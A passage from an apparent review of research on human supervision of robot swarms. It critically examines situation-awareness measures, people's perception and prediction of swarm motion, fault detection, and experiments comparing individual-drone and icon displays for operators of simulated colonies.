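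The researchers' task analysis started from two goals: getting the robots to the target in time and keeping them out of hazards. For example, an operator needs to know the positions of the robots and the target (perception), which region holds the most working robots (comprehension), and how many will be near the target in a few seconds (projection).

Each five-minute task stopped twice. At each stop, the screen went blank and participants answered 14 SAGAT probes by choosing from five options or marking squares on a grid. They filled in SART at the end. Everyone did one task with each of the three kinds of hazard, then repeated all three in a different order, which made 186 tasks.

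The usual advice on SAGAT is to wait three minutes before the first freeze and three more before the second, but this procedure had two freezes in five minutes. Participants also watched a ten-minute video instead of doing the three to five practice trials that the guidelines recommend, so the first round partly served as practice.

The main measure of performance was the distance from the centre of the surviving robots to the target at the end of the task. In the second round, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to finish with their robots closer to the target. The researchers averaged each person's results across the three tasks and used a rank correlation, in which −1 would mean that the most aware person finished closest, the second most aware finished second closest, and so on. The correlation with distance was −0.61 for the overall SAGAT score and, by level, −0.64 for perception,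 −0.32 for comprehension and −0.60 for projection. SART scores did not correlate significantly with distance.

Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that perception and projection matter most and that designers should support them. Their sample of 31 people is too small to show that comprehension matters less. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to zero for comprehension, and from about −0.8 to −0.3 for projection.

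The results also varied by type of hazard. With spreading hazards, the correlation with distance was −0.58 for the overall score and −0.63 for projection. With moving hazards, only perception correlated moderately with distance (−0.54), and with distributed hazards no score did. The paper reports some values inconsistently. It also gives −0.57 for perception across all tasks and −0.64 for the overall score with spreading hazards.

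The paper has a larger inconsistency in its comparison of SAGAT with SART. It reports a correlation of −0.51 between them but describes this as agreement, with people who were more aware also feeling more aware. A negative correlation would mean that people who were more aware tended to feel less aware. Either the sign or the description is wrong, so the study cannot show whether swarm operators judge their own awareness well.

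### What the correlation leaves open

Participants in this group with higher awareness tended to perform better (a correlation of −0.61), but this doesn't establish that awareness brought the robots closer. Some participants may have been quicker with a tablet or better at reading maps, which would have improved both scores.

Performance could also influence measured awareness. When the robots have gathered at the target, an operator can easily say where most of them are, how far they are from the target, and how many will be near it in a few seconds. These questions are hard to answer when the robots are scattered, so an operator whose robots happened to gather early would have faced an easier test.

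The figures for perception and projection may be similar because a swarm changes little over a few seconds, so a person who knows where the robots are can usually say where they will be. Projecting which site a colony will choose several minutes later takes much more than knowing the robots' current positions, and this study did not test anything comparable.

Some of the analysis favours a strong result. The researchers concentrated on the second round partly because it had produced more significant correlations. They also used the correlation of −0.61 between distance and awareness as evidence both that distance is a good measure of performance and that awareness goes with performance, but one figure cannot independently support both conclusions.

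Between the two rounds, however, the median distance fell from 7.8 m to 2.5 m with distributed hazards and rose from 2.4 m to 9.5 m with moving hazards. Neither the overall SAGAT score nor the overall SART score changed significantly in either case. Something other than measured awareness, such as practice, luck or the timing of the hazards, evidently affected where the robots ended up.

The team's companion paper, *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), covers the same 186 tasks and adds the number of robots lost:

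| Hazard | Median distance from target | Median robots lost, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed | 5.8 m | 3.5 |
| Moving | 6.0 m | 7 |
| Spreading | 16.7 m | 4.5 |

Measured by distance, people did about equally well against distributed and moving hazards, but they lost twice as many robots to the moving hazards. The distance measure doesn't reflect these losses because it excludes robots that stop working. An operator who lost ten robots and brought the other ten to the target would get an excellent score. The correlation of −0.61 therefore concerns only one of the two goals in the researchers' task analysis.

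At least one robot finished within 12 m of the target in 98% of the tasks, and the centre of the group did in 67%. Wattearachchi and colleagues credit the interface for this, but nobody used a different interface and no swarm ran without an operator. Since the robots can find the target by themselves, the figures don't show how much the operator or the display contributed.

### Why scores from different studies don't compare

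Strybel and colleagues warn that probe scores can be compared only within a single experiment, because each experiment has its own questions. A SAGAT score of 70% in one study and 60% in another therefore does not necessarily show a difference in awareness.

Guessing is one reason. Durso and colleagues offered two answers to each question, so a person who knew nothing would average 50%. With five equally plausible answers, the average would be 20%. If g is the score from pure guessing and p is the observed score, the share of answers a person really knew is roughly

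$$\frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

After correction for guessing, a score of 70% means that a person knew 40% of the answers on a two-choice test and about 63% on a five-choice test. The correction assumes that people guess whenever they are unsure. Wattearachchi and colleagues told their participants to choose "I don't know" when unsure, so a cautious person could score lower than a bold one who knew no more.

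Questions also vary in difficulty. "Does Near have more supporters than Far?" is easier than "How many supporters does Near have?", and the second gets harder as the experimenter allows less error. The UNSW team gave partial marks for squares close to the correct one, which would give higher scores than all-or-nothing marking.

The mix of levels in a test can change an operator's score even when accuracy at each level stays the same. For example, an operator might answer 90% of perception probes correctly, 70% of comprehension probes and 50% of projection probes. The expected score would be 78% on a test with six perception probes and two of each other kind, but 62% on a test with six projection probes and two of each other kind. A designer could therefore make a display look better by using mostly perception probes.

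Durso and colleagues found signs that the mix of questions about the present and the future could even determine whether a higher score went with better or worse performance. They counted the instructions each controller still had to give when the simulation stopped; fewer meant more efficient work. In the SAGAT sessions, controllers who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer instructions left, but those who answered more questions about the present correctly had more left. The four controllers who did well only on the present averaged 24 remaining instructions, while the two who did well only on the future averaged 8. The researchers suggest that attending to the present may leave less attention for the future.

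That finding rests on very little data. Each controller answered three questions about the present and three about the future, and "doing well" meant getting at least two of the three right. Each question had two possible answers, so someone guessing would do well half the time. The study doesn't establish the pattern even for air traffic control, but it is worth testing on swarms, where an operator absorbed in tracking individual drones might miss that the whole swarm is drifting.

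### Good awareness and poor results

Across many kinds of work, awareness and performance are only loosely related. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, which means awareness accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so the UNSW figure is at the strong end. Its sign is negative only because a shorter distance is better. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate. Bakdash and colleagues conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

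An operator needs more than awareness to get a good result. Wattearachchi and colleagues recount a study in which pilots of a new fighter aircraft scored higher on SAGAT but did not fight better. The pilots had not yet changed their tactics to use what they now knew, and the measures of success did not suit combat. Similarly, an operator may correctly foresee that a colony will choose Near but send Far ten supporters when it needs thirty, or wait too long to order the colony to abandon Near. The colony may also choose Near by chance, even after a sensible command.

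Durso and colleagues tested something closer to oversight by planting errors in the traffic, such as a pilot who read back an instruction wrongly or did not follow it. Controllers working alone noticed half of the errors. Their scores on SAGAT, SPAM and SART, which came from other sessions, did not predict how many they caught. When a second person worked alongside them, scores on SAGAT questions about the present were somewhat predictive. With 12 controllers and four errors per session, the study could have detected only a strong relationship.

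An operator can also get a good result with poor awareness, which is common when the robots can manage alone. Cody and colleagues' unaided colonies usually chose the best site when it was the closest, so an operator who had stopped watching would usually have got a good result too. The colonies rarely chose the best site when it was the farthest, so an operator's awareness can affect the result most in those trials.

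## How well can people recognise and predict a swarm's behaviour by watching it?

A colony's decision is hard to see because a drone looks the same whichever site it supports. More of a swarm's state is visible in its motion, so an operator might be able to judge it by eye. Experimenters have tested this by showing moving dots to people and asking them whether the dots are organised, what the dots are doing and where they will go.

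### Telling organised motion from random motion

People can pick out organised motion through a great deal of noise. In *Motion perception of biological swarms* (2015), Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues showed sixteen students recordings of a real school of 256 fish, drawn as white dots. The students memorised a short clip and then had to pick it out from pairs of clips in which 10% to 100% of the dots moved at random. In half the blocks of trials, the researchers also scrambled the school by shifting each fish's path to a random place nearby, which preserved the individual movements but destroyed the pattern. The students were right 89.3% of the time with intact schools and 80.5% with scrambled ones. They could still score 75% with intact schools when noise made up 93% of the dots, which leaves about 18 fish, but with scrambled schools they could reach that score only up to 82% noise.

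The noise was fairly easy to discount, however, because the random dots moved at less than a tenth of the fish's average speed and vanished after a sixth of a second. A faulty robot may look much more like its neighbours than these dots looked like the fish.

In a second experiment, four experienced observers judged which way the dots were moving. They tolerated 94% noise when the dots formed a rotating square, 88% with the fish, and 86% when the dots spiralled without any fixed arrangement. Two of the four were authors or collaborators, so this result needs repeating. Seiffert and colleagues conclude that people see a swarm as one overall motion and don't use the specialised perception that lets them recognise a walking person from a few dots on the joints. They infer that a display of the swarm's general shape could work as well as one that shows every member, but they did not test this.

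In *Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior* (2018), researchers studied what leads people to call motion "swarming" by having thirty people judge 144 simulations of 100 particles. They varied the strength of attraction, alignment and repulsion across the simulations, or switched them off. Earlier mathematical measures had classed 90 of the simulations as swarming, meaning the particles stayed together while moving in different directions, like gnats. People called these "swarming" 73% of the time and the other 54 only 13% of the time, but they did not all agree on any simulation.

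Participants took 0.8 seconds on average to decide whether the particles were grouped, but 1.8 seconds to decide whether they were moving the same way. A single glance can show that particles are close together, but judging their direction requires watching them for a while. An operator can therefore probably recognise a swarm's shape faster than its heading.

People also see organisation that isn't there. *The Wolfpack Effect* describes displays in which darts move at random but keep pointing at a moving disc. The darts appear to hunt the disc together, which makes viewers worse at detecting real pursuit. Many swarm displays mark each robot's heading with an arrow or triangle, so they could create the same illusion.

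People can see differences that simple measurements miss. *A Turing test for collective motion* (2015) compared real fish schools with a model that matched them in order and cohesion, and members of the public playing an online game could still tell the two apart. A display that reports only order and cohesion would leave out whatever the players noticed.

### Naming the behaviour

*Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) reports four experiments. In the first, 72 people recruited online watched 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots and named the behaviour. The robots gathered in one place (rendezvous), travelled in a common direction (flocking) or moved away from their neighbours (dispersion). Each person saw six videos of each behaviour and six of random motion.

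In the first video of each behaviour, half the robots moved at random, a noise level of 50%. Each correct answer raised the noise halfway to 100%, first to 75% and then to 87.5%, and each wrong answer lowered it halfway back towards 50%. The highest noise level at which people could still name the behaviour averaged 85%. Rendezvous was the easiest to recognise, and flocking and dispersion did not differ reliably. People who watched for longer recognised flocking at higher noise levels, probably because the robots take time to align their directions. Several participants said they had unfocused their eyes to take in the whole group.

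The 85% figure is approximate. Walker treats the noise level of each person's last correct answer as the highest at which they succeeded, but someone who succeeds at 87.5% and fails at 94% next sees a video at 72%, so their last correct answer can be at a lower noise level than an earlier one. The figure may also not apply to smaller swarms. With 2,048 robots, 85% noise leaves about 300 behaving normally, but in a swarm of 50 it would leave seven or eight.

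People recognised purely random motion less often than any of the three behaviours. An operator who also mistook random motion for a behaviour could think a swarm was still flocking after it had lost its coordination. However, three-quarters of the videos contained a behaviour, so naming one when unsure was a sensible guess. Operators who expected failures might guess differently.

### Predicting where the swarm will be

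Walker's second experiment, which Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) also published as *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, moved from recognition to prediction. Twenty-six people watched 256 robots for 30 seconds at a time and drew on a touch screen the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end. They could redraw it as often as they liked. Everyone saw each of the three behaviours twice on each of four displays:

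- *Full information* showed every robot's position and heading.
- *Centre and ellipse* showed a cross at the swarm's centre, an ellipse around the whole swarm and a smaller ellipse around the middle half of the robots.
- *Edge leaders* showed up to eight robots that define the smallest ellipse around the swarm.
- *Spread leaders* showed robots scattered through the swarm, chosen so that nearly every other robot was in contact with one of them.

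The published abstract calls the centre an average position, but the dissertation defines it as the midpoint between the swarm's extreme coordinates, so a single straggler could shift the cross.

Walker scored each drawing by its overlap with the swarm's final outline. If D is the area a person drew and F is the area the swarm finally covered, the accuracy is

$$A = \frac{\text{area of } D \cap F}{\text{area of } D \cup F}$$

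Scores range from 0% for a drawing that misses the swarm entirely to 100% for a perfect one. A circle of the right size drawn half a radius off would score about 52%.

| Display | Numbers sent per update | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 768 | 50.5% |
| Centre and ellipse | 34 | 51.2% |
| Edge leaders | up to 16 | 45.5% |
| Spread leaders | 2 to 256 | 46.9% |

Participants predicted as accurately with the centre and ellipse as with full information, using less than a twentieth of the data. Both leader displays led to less accurate predictions, perhaps because people had to work out the swarm's shape from a few moving points. Participants still strongly preferred full information, and none ranked a leader display first.

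This result supports Seiffert and colleagues' suggestion that people need the general shape more than the individual members. But the task favoured the ellipse, because participants had to draw an outline and the ellipse already gave them one. Walker notes that leader displays might work better when an operator has to judge something else, such as whether the robots agree on a direction or are still in contact.

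The differences between displays are also less certain than they appear from the statistics. The analysis treated about 1,650 drawings from 26 people as independent, and more than half came in the last 15 seconds of a trial, when the swarm was already close to its final position. Among drawings from the first 15 seconds, the displays did not differ overall, though a few differences remained within particular behaviours. For rendezvous, for example, the centre and ellipse scored 37.5% and the spread leaders 31.7%.

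The behaviour mattered much more than the display:

| Behaviour | All predictions | First 15 seconds only |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 65.8% | 63.1% |
| Rendezvous | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Flocking | 40.0% | 25.4% |

People were worst at predicting a flock early on, when the robots had had little time to turn from random starting directions to a common one.

Dispersion's high scores don't necessarily mean that people foresee it better, because the same error lowers the overlap score less for large shapes. If a swarm ends as a circle with a radius of 10 m and someone draws one of 12 m around the same centre, the score is 69%. With a final radius of 30 m, the same 2 m error gives 88%. There is no baseline score for tracing the swarm's current outline, so it is hard to say how much of a 50% score reflects foresight.

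In Walker's third experiment, 21 people steered a flock of 256 robots around obstacles to a goal 80 m away. They took longest with the edge leaders display, and their times with the other three displays did not differ reliably. The task paused three times per trial for participants to draw the swarm's outline and heading. They judged its outline best with full information or the ellipse, and its heading best with full information. More accurate participants tended to reach the goal sooner, but accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in time. Participants ranked the spread leaders as the least helpful display even though they were slower with the edge leaders, so an operator's preference is a poor guide to which display works.

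### Following a swarm out of sight

Operators often have to keep track of a swarm they can't see because it has gone behind a building or the radio link has dropped. In *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* (2023), Alzihabi, Elkin-Frankston and colleagues, a team that included US Army researchers, had people follow a small group of triangles on a screen until it disappeared, then click to estimate its hidden movement. According to a brief of the same title from Mobility Engineering, the 24 participants saw groups move in straight lines, arcs and waves, with the triangles either moving in lockstep or following a leader.

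People underestimated the time involved, which suggests that an operator would expect a hidden swarm to reappear sooner than it would. They also judged its position less accurately when its path was complex. It made little difference whether the triangles moved in lockstep or followed a leader. Participants' eyes followed arcs more closely than straight lines or waves, so the researchers warn against relying on a single measure of performance.

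*Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* (2019), a similar earlier study, gave partly different results. People predicted the centre of a moving group more accurately when it moved in lockstep than when it followed a leader, and more accurately on a wave than on a parabola. The researchers had also found that a group's apparent heading biased judgements of its centre, even when the group was standing still. The two studies therefore don't support a general ranking of which paths are easier to predict, but in both, people made systematic errors even with small groups and simple motion.

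Mobility Engineering reports that people can track only about three to five separate objects at once. They see larger sets as a group and can quickly estimate its average position, direction or size. This limit is one reason to expect an operator to think about a swarm as a whole.

### Do people perceive the swarm's collective state?

Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016), in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, make this expectation into a principle. They propose two invariants, by which they mean regularities that should hold across many kinds of swarm:

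- What a person fundamentally perceives in a swarm is its collective state.
- There is a trade-off between span, the number of robots a person observes or influences, and persistence, how long the person does so.

One simulated swarm has two collective states, a flock and a torus (a ring of circling robots). The same rules can produce either state, and each is an attractor, meaning the swarm tends to return to it after a small disturbance.

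Brown and colleagues support the first invariant by testing its consequences. If people perceive collective states, there should be swarms with stable, recognisable states, and people should be able to identify a state from only some of the robots, switch the swarm between states and adjust the state it is in. The researchers offer evidence for each consequence but acknowledge that even together these don't prove that people perceive collective states. A person who watched only a few robots and ignored the group might manage the same tasks.

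The evidence that people can identify a state from partial information is the weakest. Brown and colleagues themselves judged that watching 2% of the robots for 20 time steps, or 20% for 2 steps, was enough to distinguish a flock from a torus. They also trained a simple statistical classifier on each robot's turning rate and number of neighbours, and it identified the state accurately from a small sample of a 100-robot swarm. The classifier's accuracy shows that a few robots provide enough information to identify the state, but not that people can use it. Better evidence comes from Walker's participants, who named behaviours despite heavy noise and often described looking at the whole group.

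In a steering test by Brown and colleagues, 33 participants each managed four flocks of 100 robots. The display showed one flock at a time, with only 20 or 2 of its robots visible. In pilot trials, people took too long to judge a flock's direction precisely enough to steer it. The researchers therefore added a computed estimate of the heading and its uncertainty to the display, so participants did not have to judge the heading by eye.

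The calculations behind that estimate illustrate the second invariant. To estimate a flock's heading to within 5°, the computer needed 0.2 seconds of data with 20 robots visible, but 7.2 seconds with only 2 visible. The flock could turn during those 7.2 seconds.

### Noticing that robots are failing

Recognising a healthy flock is easier than noticing that one has begun to fail. In Walker's fourth experiment, 22 people searched for hidden targets with 32 robots. In some trials, the robots' tendency to align with one another dropped by 40% at five random moments. Participants rated their trust in the swarm as they worked, and their ratings did not differ reliably between trials with and without these failures. They found about as many targets in both kinds of trial, so the failures may have been too mild to matter. The experiment measured trust, not whether participants detected the failures,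 and someone can notice a fault and still trust the swarm.

When viewers look for failures in simulated flocks, the share of failing robots affects their judgements, but there is no good evidence that detection becomes steadily easier as the share rises. One reason may be that the rest of the swarm can hide a fault. *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* describes a method for robots to detect a faulty member from its behaviour. When all the robots performed the same behaviour, the method detected five kinds of fault 89% of the time on average, but two other kinds only 55% and 32% of the time. Some faults were hard to detect because healthy robots compensated for the faulty one, and others because the broken part was not in use, so the robot behaved normally.

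An operator watching the motion would notice nothing in such cases either, so the robots have to report their own condition and the display has to show it. Wattearachchi and colleagues did something similar in their hazard experiment by colouring disabled robots light blue and trapped ones yellow, so participants did not have to infer a failure from a robot's movement.

*Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms*, a recent paper, presents a method for automatically detecting robots that degrade gradually, tested on simulated swarms of 2 to 10 robots. Gradual wear is also hard for a human observer to spot, because the robot's behaviour does not visibly change at any single moment.

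Recent work on how people perceive swarms has focused on their impressions. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), 16 people each steered one robot in a group towards a target and then rated the team as they might rate a human one. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* reports 20 trials with robots that ran an automated cloakroom. The robots seemed more or less predictable depending on whether they moved in a grid or more organically, while trust depended mainly on how well they performed. A swarm can seem predictable to people who would predict it badly, and neither experiment measured whether people could spot a failing swarm.

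### Smooth motion and sudden changes

An operator who knows a flock's heading can extend it a short way into the future. Brown and colleagues simulated 100 flocks for 500 seconds without anyone steering them and found that their headings wandered at random. The average size of the error after t seconds, in degrees, is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 t}{\pi}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1.707$$

This gives errors of 3.3° after 10 seconds, 5° after 23 seconds and 10° after 92 seconds. Even someone who read the initial heading perfectly would make these errors, and a real operator would add their own. But the error grows gradually, so an operator can correct it by looking again. Designers can also make the motion easier to read. Kim and Follmer (2021) tried this in *Generating Legible and Glanceable Swarm Robot Motion*, using the robots' paths, collective behaviour and density to draw people's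 attention to the group's goal.

A swarm's appearance can be misleading when its collective state is changing. *Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior* notes that swarm models can have several stable states and switch between them abruptly. In simulations, Brown and colleagues influenced some of the robots for 200 seconds to change the swarm's state, then stopped and let it settle for 50 seconds. When they pulled robots in a torus towards a distant point, the swarm became a flock, but it usually returned to a torus once the pull stopped. When they tried to turn a flock into a torus by changing the robots' headings, the torus often formed only after they stopped.

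Someone who predicted the final state from the swarm's current shape would often have been wrong in both cases. The unstable flock's stretched shape was a visible clue, but only to an observer who knew what it meant. A computer with an accurate model could simulate what would happen with and without the operator's influence, starting from the robots' current positions and headings.

None of these researchers asked people to predict a switch between states, so the expectation that people would do badly is inferred from how swarms behave. The experiments support relying on an operator to recognise a familiar behaviour, judge roughly where the swarm is and predict a steady course several seconds ahead. They also suggest that an operator needs a computer's help to estimate a precise heading from a few visible robots, find faults that don't alter the motion, and judge how close a swarm is to changing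 state.

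## Should a display show every robot or the group as a whole?

Walker's participants could predict a swarm's outline from an ellipse, but an ellipse can't show how a colony's support divides among its sites. To show that, the designer can either draw every drone and let the operator estimate the division, or count the drones for each site and display the totals.

Roundtree and colleagues compared the two approaches on the four-colony task. They published the results in *Swarm Intelligence* in 2021.

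### Two displays of the same four colonies

The drone display, called Individual Agents, shows all 800 drones as dots on a map. Uncommitted drones are yellow, favouring drones are green, and committed and executing drones are blue. Each hub is a rectangle with a Roman numeral, and each discovered site is a numbered rectangle, with brighter green for more valuable sites. Drones that favour a site form a visible stream between it and the hub, so the operator can watch support grow but has to estimate its size by eye.

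The icon display, called Collective, doesn't show individual drones. Each colony is a rectangle divided into quarters, one for each state a drone can be in, and a quarter turns a brighter white as more drones enter that state. Each site's icon has a green half for the site's value and a blue half for its support. The blue half reflects only the colony that supports the site most and doesn't identify that colony, which matters when two colonies can reach the same site. A blue outline appears around a site once a colony's support for it passes 30%.

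Both displays have the same three commands and the same pop-up windows. Right-clicking a colony shows how many of its drones are in each state, and right-clicking a site shows what percentage of each colony supports it. An operator who opened these windows could therefore get the same numbers from either display.

### What the experiment measured

The researchers analysed data from 56 people, 28 for each display. They had excluded five others from the drone group, four because of software failures and one because the procedure had varied. Each person supervised the colonies for two sessions of about ten minutes, with 16 new sites in each. The most valuable sites lay near the hubs in the easy session and farther away in the hard one. The colonies used Cody and colleagues' distance-correcting algorithm, which let them finish every decision without help.

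The researchers asked six probe questions per session, one every minute starting at 50 seconds. Examples are "What collectives are investigating Target 3?" (perception), "Which Collective has achieved a majority support for Target 7?" (comprehension) and "Will support for Target 1 decrease?" (projection). As in SPAM, the task continued and the display stayed visible during the questions, but the researchers scored the percentage of correct answers rather than response speed.

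| Measure | Drone display | Icon display | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes correct, all levels | 65.3% | 89.9% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Perception | 58.6% | 91.7% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Comprehension | 72.3% | 88.4% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Projection | 65.5% | 89.9% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Best site chosen, all decisions | 75.0% | 88.4% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Best site chosen, easy | 81.4% | 94.4% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
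| Best site chosen, hard | 66.2% | 81.4% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Minutes per decision, all | 4.32 | 3.97 | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Minutes per decision, easy | 3.77 | 3.37 | Yes (p = 0.04) |
| Minutes per decision, hard | 5.09 | 4.67 | Yes (p = 0.04) |
| Screen covered while answering a probe | 30.1% | 31.4% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Clutter near the object asked about | 34.3% | 35.6% | No |
| Overall workload (0 to 100) | 62.1 | 57.1 | No |
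| Mental demand (part of workload) | 19.3 | 23.6 | Yes (p = 0.04) |
| Frustration (part of workload) | 7.4 | 4.7 | No |
| Average value of the chosen site (67 to 100) | 90.3 | 92.1 | No |

The icon group did better on awareness, success and speed. Its members also rated their own awareness significantly higher on a short form of SART (6.7 against 4.6).

The evidence on speed is weaker than it appears in the table. The tests on decisions treated all 672, made by 56 people, as independent, although one person's decisions resemble one another and colonies in the same session compete for sites. That makes the p-values too small, and the differences in time were only just significant. The difference in success is more convincing because it is large. The probe results don't have this problem, because the researchers compared one score per person.

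The display seems to matter more when measured by success rate than by site value. The icon group chose the best site 13 percentage points more often, but its sites were worth only about two points more on average, a difference that could be due to chance. A colony that takes a site worth 94 when the best is worth 95 counts as a failure, just like one that takes a site worth 67. Many of the drone group's failures must have been near misses, and whether those matter depends on the mission.

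### Workload and clutter

Roundtree and colleagues list lower workload as an advantage of the icon display, but the evidence doesn't support this. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that combines six ratings into one score. The overall scores did not differ significantly, and the icon group reported more mental demand.

The researchers also infer that the icon group felt less successful, because its average for performance, one of the six ratings, was 5.1 against the drone group's 10.7. On the standard questionnaire, however, a higher performance score means that people felt less successful, and it adds to the workload score. This study seems to have used the same scoring, since the six averages add up to the overall score, so the icon group probably felt more successful.

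Surprisingly, the display without drones had more clutter, measured by how much of the screen was covered, because the icon group had more windows open. The researchers counted each drone as 64 square pixels, so all 800 cover 2.5% of the screen. One site window covers 1.6%, so two open windows take up more room than all the drones together. Fixed parts of the interface, such as the command area, cover another 24% on either display.

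This measure doesn't account for movement or overlap. Hundreds of moving dots may distract an operator more than a stationary window of the same total area. The researchers also didn't know the size of the icon group's screen, so they assumed it was the same size as the other screen.

Larger colonies add more drones to the screen but no more clutter from icons. By the same calculation, 10,000 drones would cover about 31% of the screen if none overlapped. Roundtree and colleagues expect any benefit of watching the drones to disappear at about 10,000, but they tested only 800.

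### Did the icons help, or the numbers?

Some of the icon group's advantage may have come from reading exact numbers in the pop-up windows instead of from the icons. Both groups could open these windows, and 16 of the 24 probe questions depended on numbers that appeared only there. The icon group kept the chosen site's window open for 31% of the decision, compared with 22% for the drone group, a significant difference. In the drone group, people who opened or closed more site windows in the 15 seconds before a comprehension probe were more likely to answer it correctly (a correlation of 0.37).

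The researchers think the use of the windows shows that the icons need improvement. They suggest printing the leading state and site on each hub, such as "F8" for a colony favouring site 8. They also suspect the drone group needed fewer windows because it could see the streams of drones. An arrow from the hub to its most supported site could give the icon display the same cue. A 2024 redesign added predictions.

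With the drone display, operators chose the best site about 4 percentage points more often than simulations of the same colonies without an operator. With the icon display, the gain was about 17 points. Both gains were similar for easy and hard decisions. Operators also saved 25 to 38 seconds per decision with the drone display and 48 to 66 seconds with the icon display.

Roundtree and colleagues report that all the gains in success are highly significant, but their test can't establish this for the drone display. It ranked single human decisions, each scored 0 or 100, against averages from simulated runs, which mostly fall in between. If people succeed three-quarters of the time, most of their decisions score 100 and outrank a simulated average of 75, even though the true success rates are equal. The 4-point gain could therefore be chance, though the 17-point gain is harder to dismiss.

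### Two groups at two universities

The main weakness of the comparison is that participants were not randomly assigned to a display. The drone group took part at Oregon State University and the icon group at Vanderbilt University, in separate evaluations with different software and possibly different screens. Any differences between the universities, experimenters or training could have contributed to the results.

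The groups looked similar on the traits the researchers measured. The drone group scored slightly higher on a mental rotation test (12.4 against 10.9 out of 24) and rated itself better at video games (4.6 against 3.6 out of 7). Neither difference was significant, and any effect they had would favour the drone display.

The icon display had an advantage because some of its users had more practice. At Oregon State, everyone used the distance-correcting algorithm in their first trial. At Vanderbilt, where the icon display was tested, participants did one trial with that algorithm and one with an older algorithm, in random order, so about half of them had already done a trial before the one used in the comparison.

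The probes may have differed too. The researchers say each person answered five perception, four comprehension and three projection questions. But the lowest perception score in the icon group was 66.7%, which is impossible with five questions marked right or wrong, so at least some of the group must have had a different mix. This could affect the overall score, but it is unlikely to explain a 33-point gap in perception scores.

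Even with random assignment, the experiment would have compared two interfaces that differed in more than whether they showed individual drones. Participants who saw the drones often confused the colonies' Roman numerals with the sites' ordinary numbers, so clearer labels might have raised their scores even with the drones still on screen. A cleaner test would give everyone the same icons, windows and labels, and show the drones to only half of the participants.

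Roundtree and colleagues also argue that icons suit people of differing ability. With the drone display, people with better spatial reasoning answered slightly more probes correctly (a correlation of 0.17), while the icon group showed no link. But half of the icon group scored about 92% or more, which left little variation in scores for ability to explain. In the drone group, awareness correlated most strongly with working memory (0.45, for projection), but the icon group never took the memory test.

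### When the algorithm changes too

A display that works well with one algorithm may work badly with another. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) examined this with data from the same 56 people, who had also supervised colonies running a simpler algorithm. Under the distance-correcting consensus algorithm, a colony can decide alone. Under the simpler, operator-led algorithm, the drones find and assess sites but can't reach agreement, so the operator has to build support and order the final move. This follow-up is not an independent replication because it used the same participants.

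| Measure | Consensus, drones | Consensus, icons | Operator-led, drones | Operator-led, icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen, easy | 81.4% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 95.9% |
| Best site chosen, hard | 66.2% | 81.4% | 60.6% | 88.5% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Perception probes | 58.6% | 91.7% | 80.0% | 94.1% |
| Comprehension probes | 72.3% | 88.4% | 65.2% | 91.4% |
| Projection probes | 65.5% | 89.9% | 52.4% | 76.8% |
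| *Investigate* commands per decision | 2.1 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Overall workload | 62.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 50.6 |

Decisions were fastest with icons and the consensus algorithm, and most accurate with icons and the operator-led algorithm. Over all decisions, the operator-led algorithm raised the icon group's success from 88% to 93%, a significant gain, but each decision took a third longer.

On hard decisions, the operator-led algorithm raised success by 7 points with icons and lowered it by 6 points with drones. Neither change was significant on its own, and the researchers compared conditions in pairs without testing whether the two changes differed. The pattern is still plausible, because a poor display does less harm to a colony that can decide alone than to one that waits for orders and so depends on what its operator can see.

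Under the operator-led algorithm, the drone group sent nearly twice as many *investigate* commands as the icon group but chose the best site less often. Six such commands give a site enough support to reach the threshold for *decide*, but the drone group averaged 8.7. The icon display marks this threshold with a blue outline. Both groups took about 0.6 minutes to send the *decide* command after the threshold was reached, so the drone group probably sent the extra commands for some reason other than missing the threshold.

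Greater involvement seems to have helped people perceive the current situation but not predict what would happen next. In the drone group, perception rose significantly under the operator-led algorithm, perhaps because people had to check how much support each site had before they could act. Practice may also have helped, because everyone used this algorithm last. Projection fell in both groups, and the fall was significant in the icon group. Under the consensus algorithm, a colony tends towards a decision of its own, which an operator can learn to expect. Under the operator-led algorithm, whether support for a site will fall depends partly on commands the operator has not yet chosen.

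Workload also depended on the combination of display and algorithm. Overall workload was significantly lower with icons under the operator-led algorithm, but not under the consensus algorithm. However, the icon group was more frustrated than the drone group under the operator-led algorithm (7.1 against 3.8), the reverse of the earlier pattern.

### Abandoning the best site, and abandoning it twice

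The most worrying behaviour was how people used the *abandon* command. Under the consensus algorithm, the best site made up an average of 32% of the sites that each person in the drone group told a colony to abandon, and 44% in the icon group, though the difference between the displays was not significant. Under the operator-led algorithm, the averages were 19% and 21%.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons, though they tested neither in the experiment. The icon display uses only half of each site's icon to show value, so a very good site may not stand out from a fairly good one. An operator who has been answering a probe may also return to a colony without knowing what it has been doing.

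Some of these commands may also have been correct. When two colonies can reach the same excellent site, ordering one to abandon it is a sensible way to keep them apart, but the measure counts this as abandoning the best site. Operators also seldom intervened against a site with real support, averaging 1.5 times with drones and 2.2 with icons, so one person's percentage can depend on very few commands.

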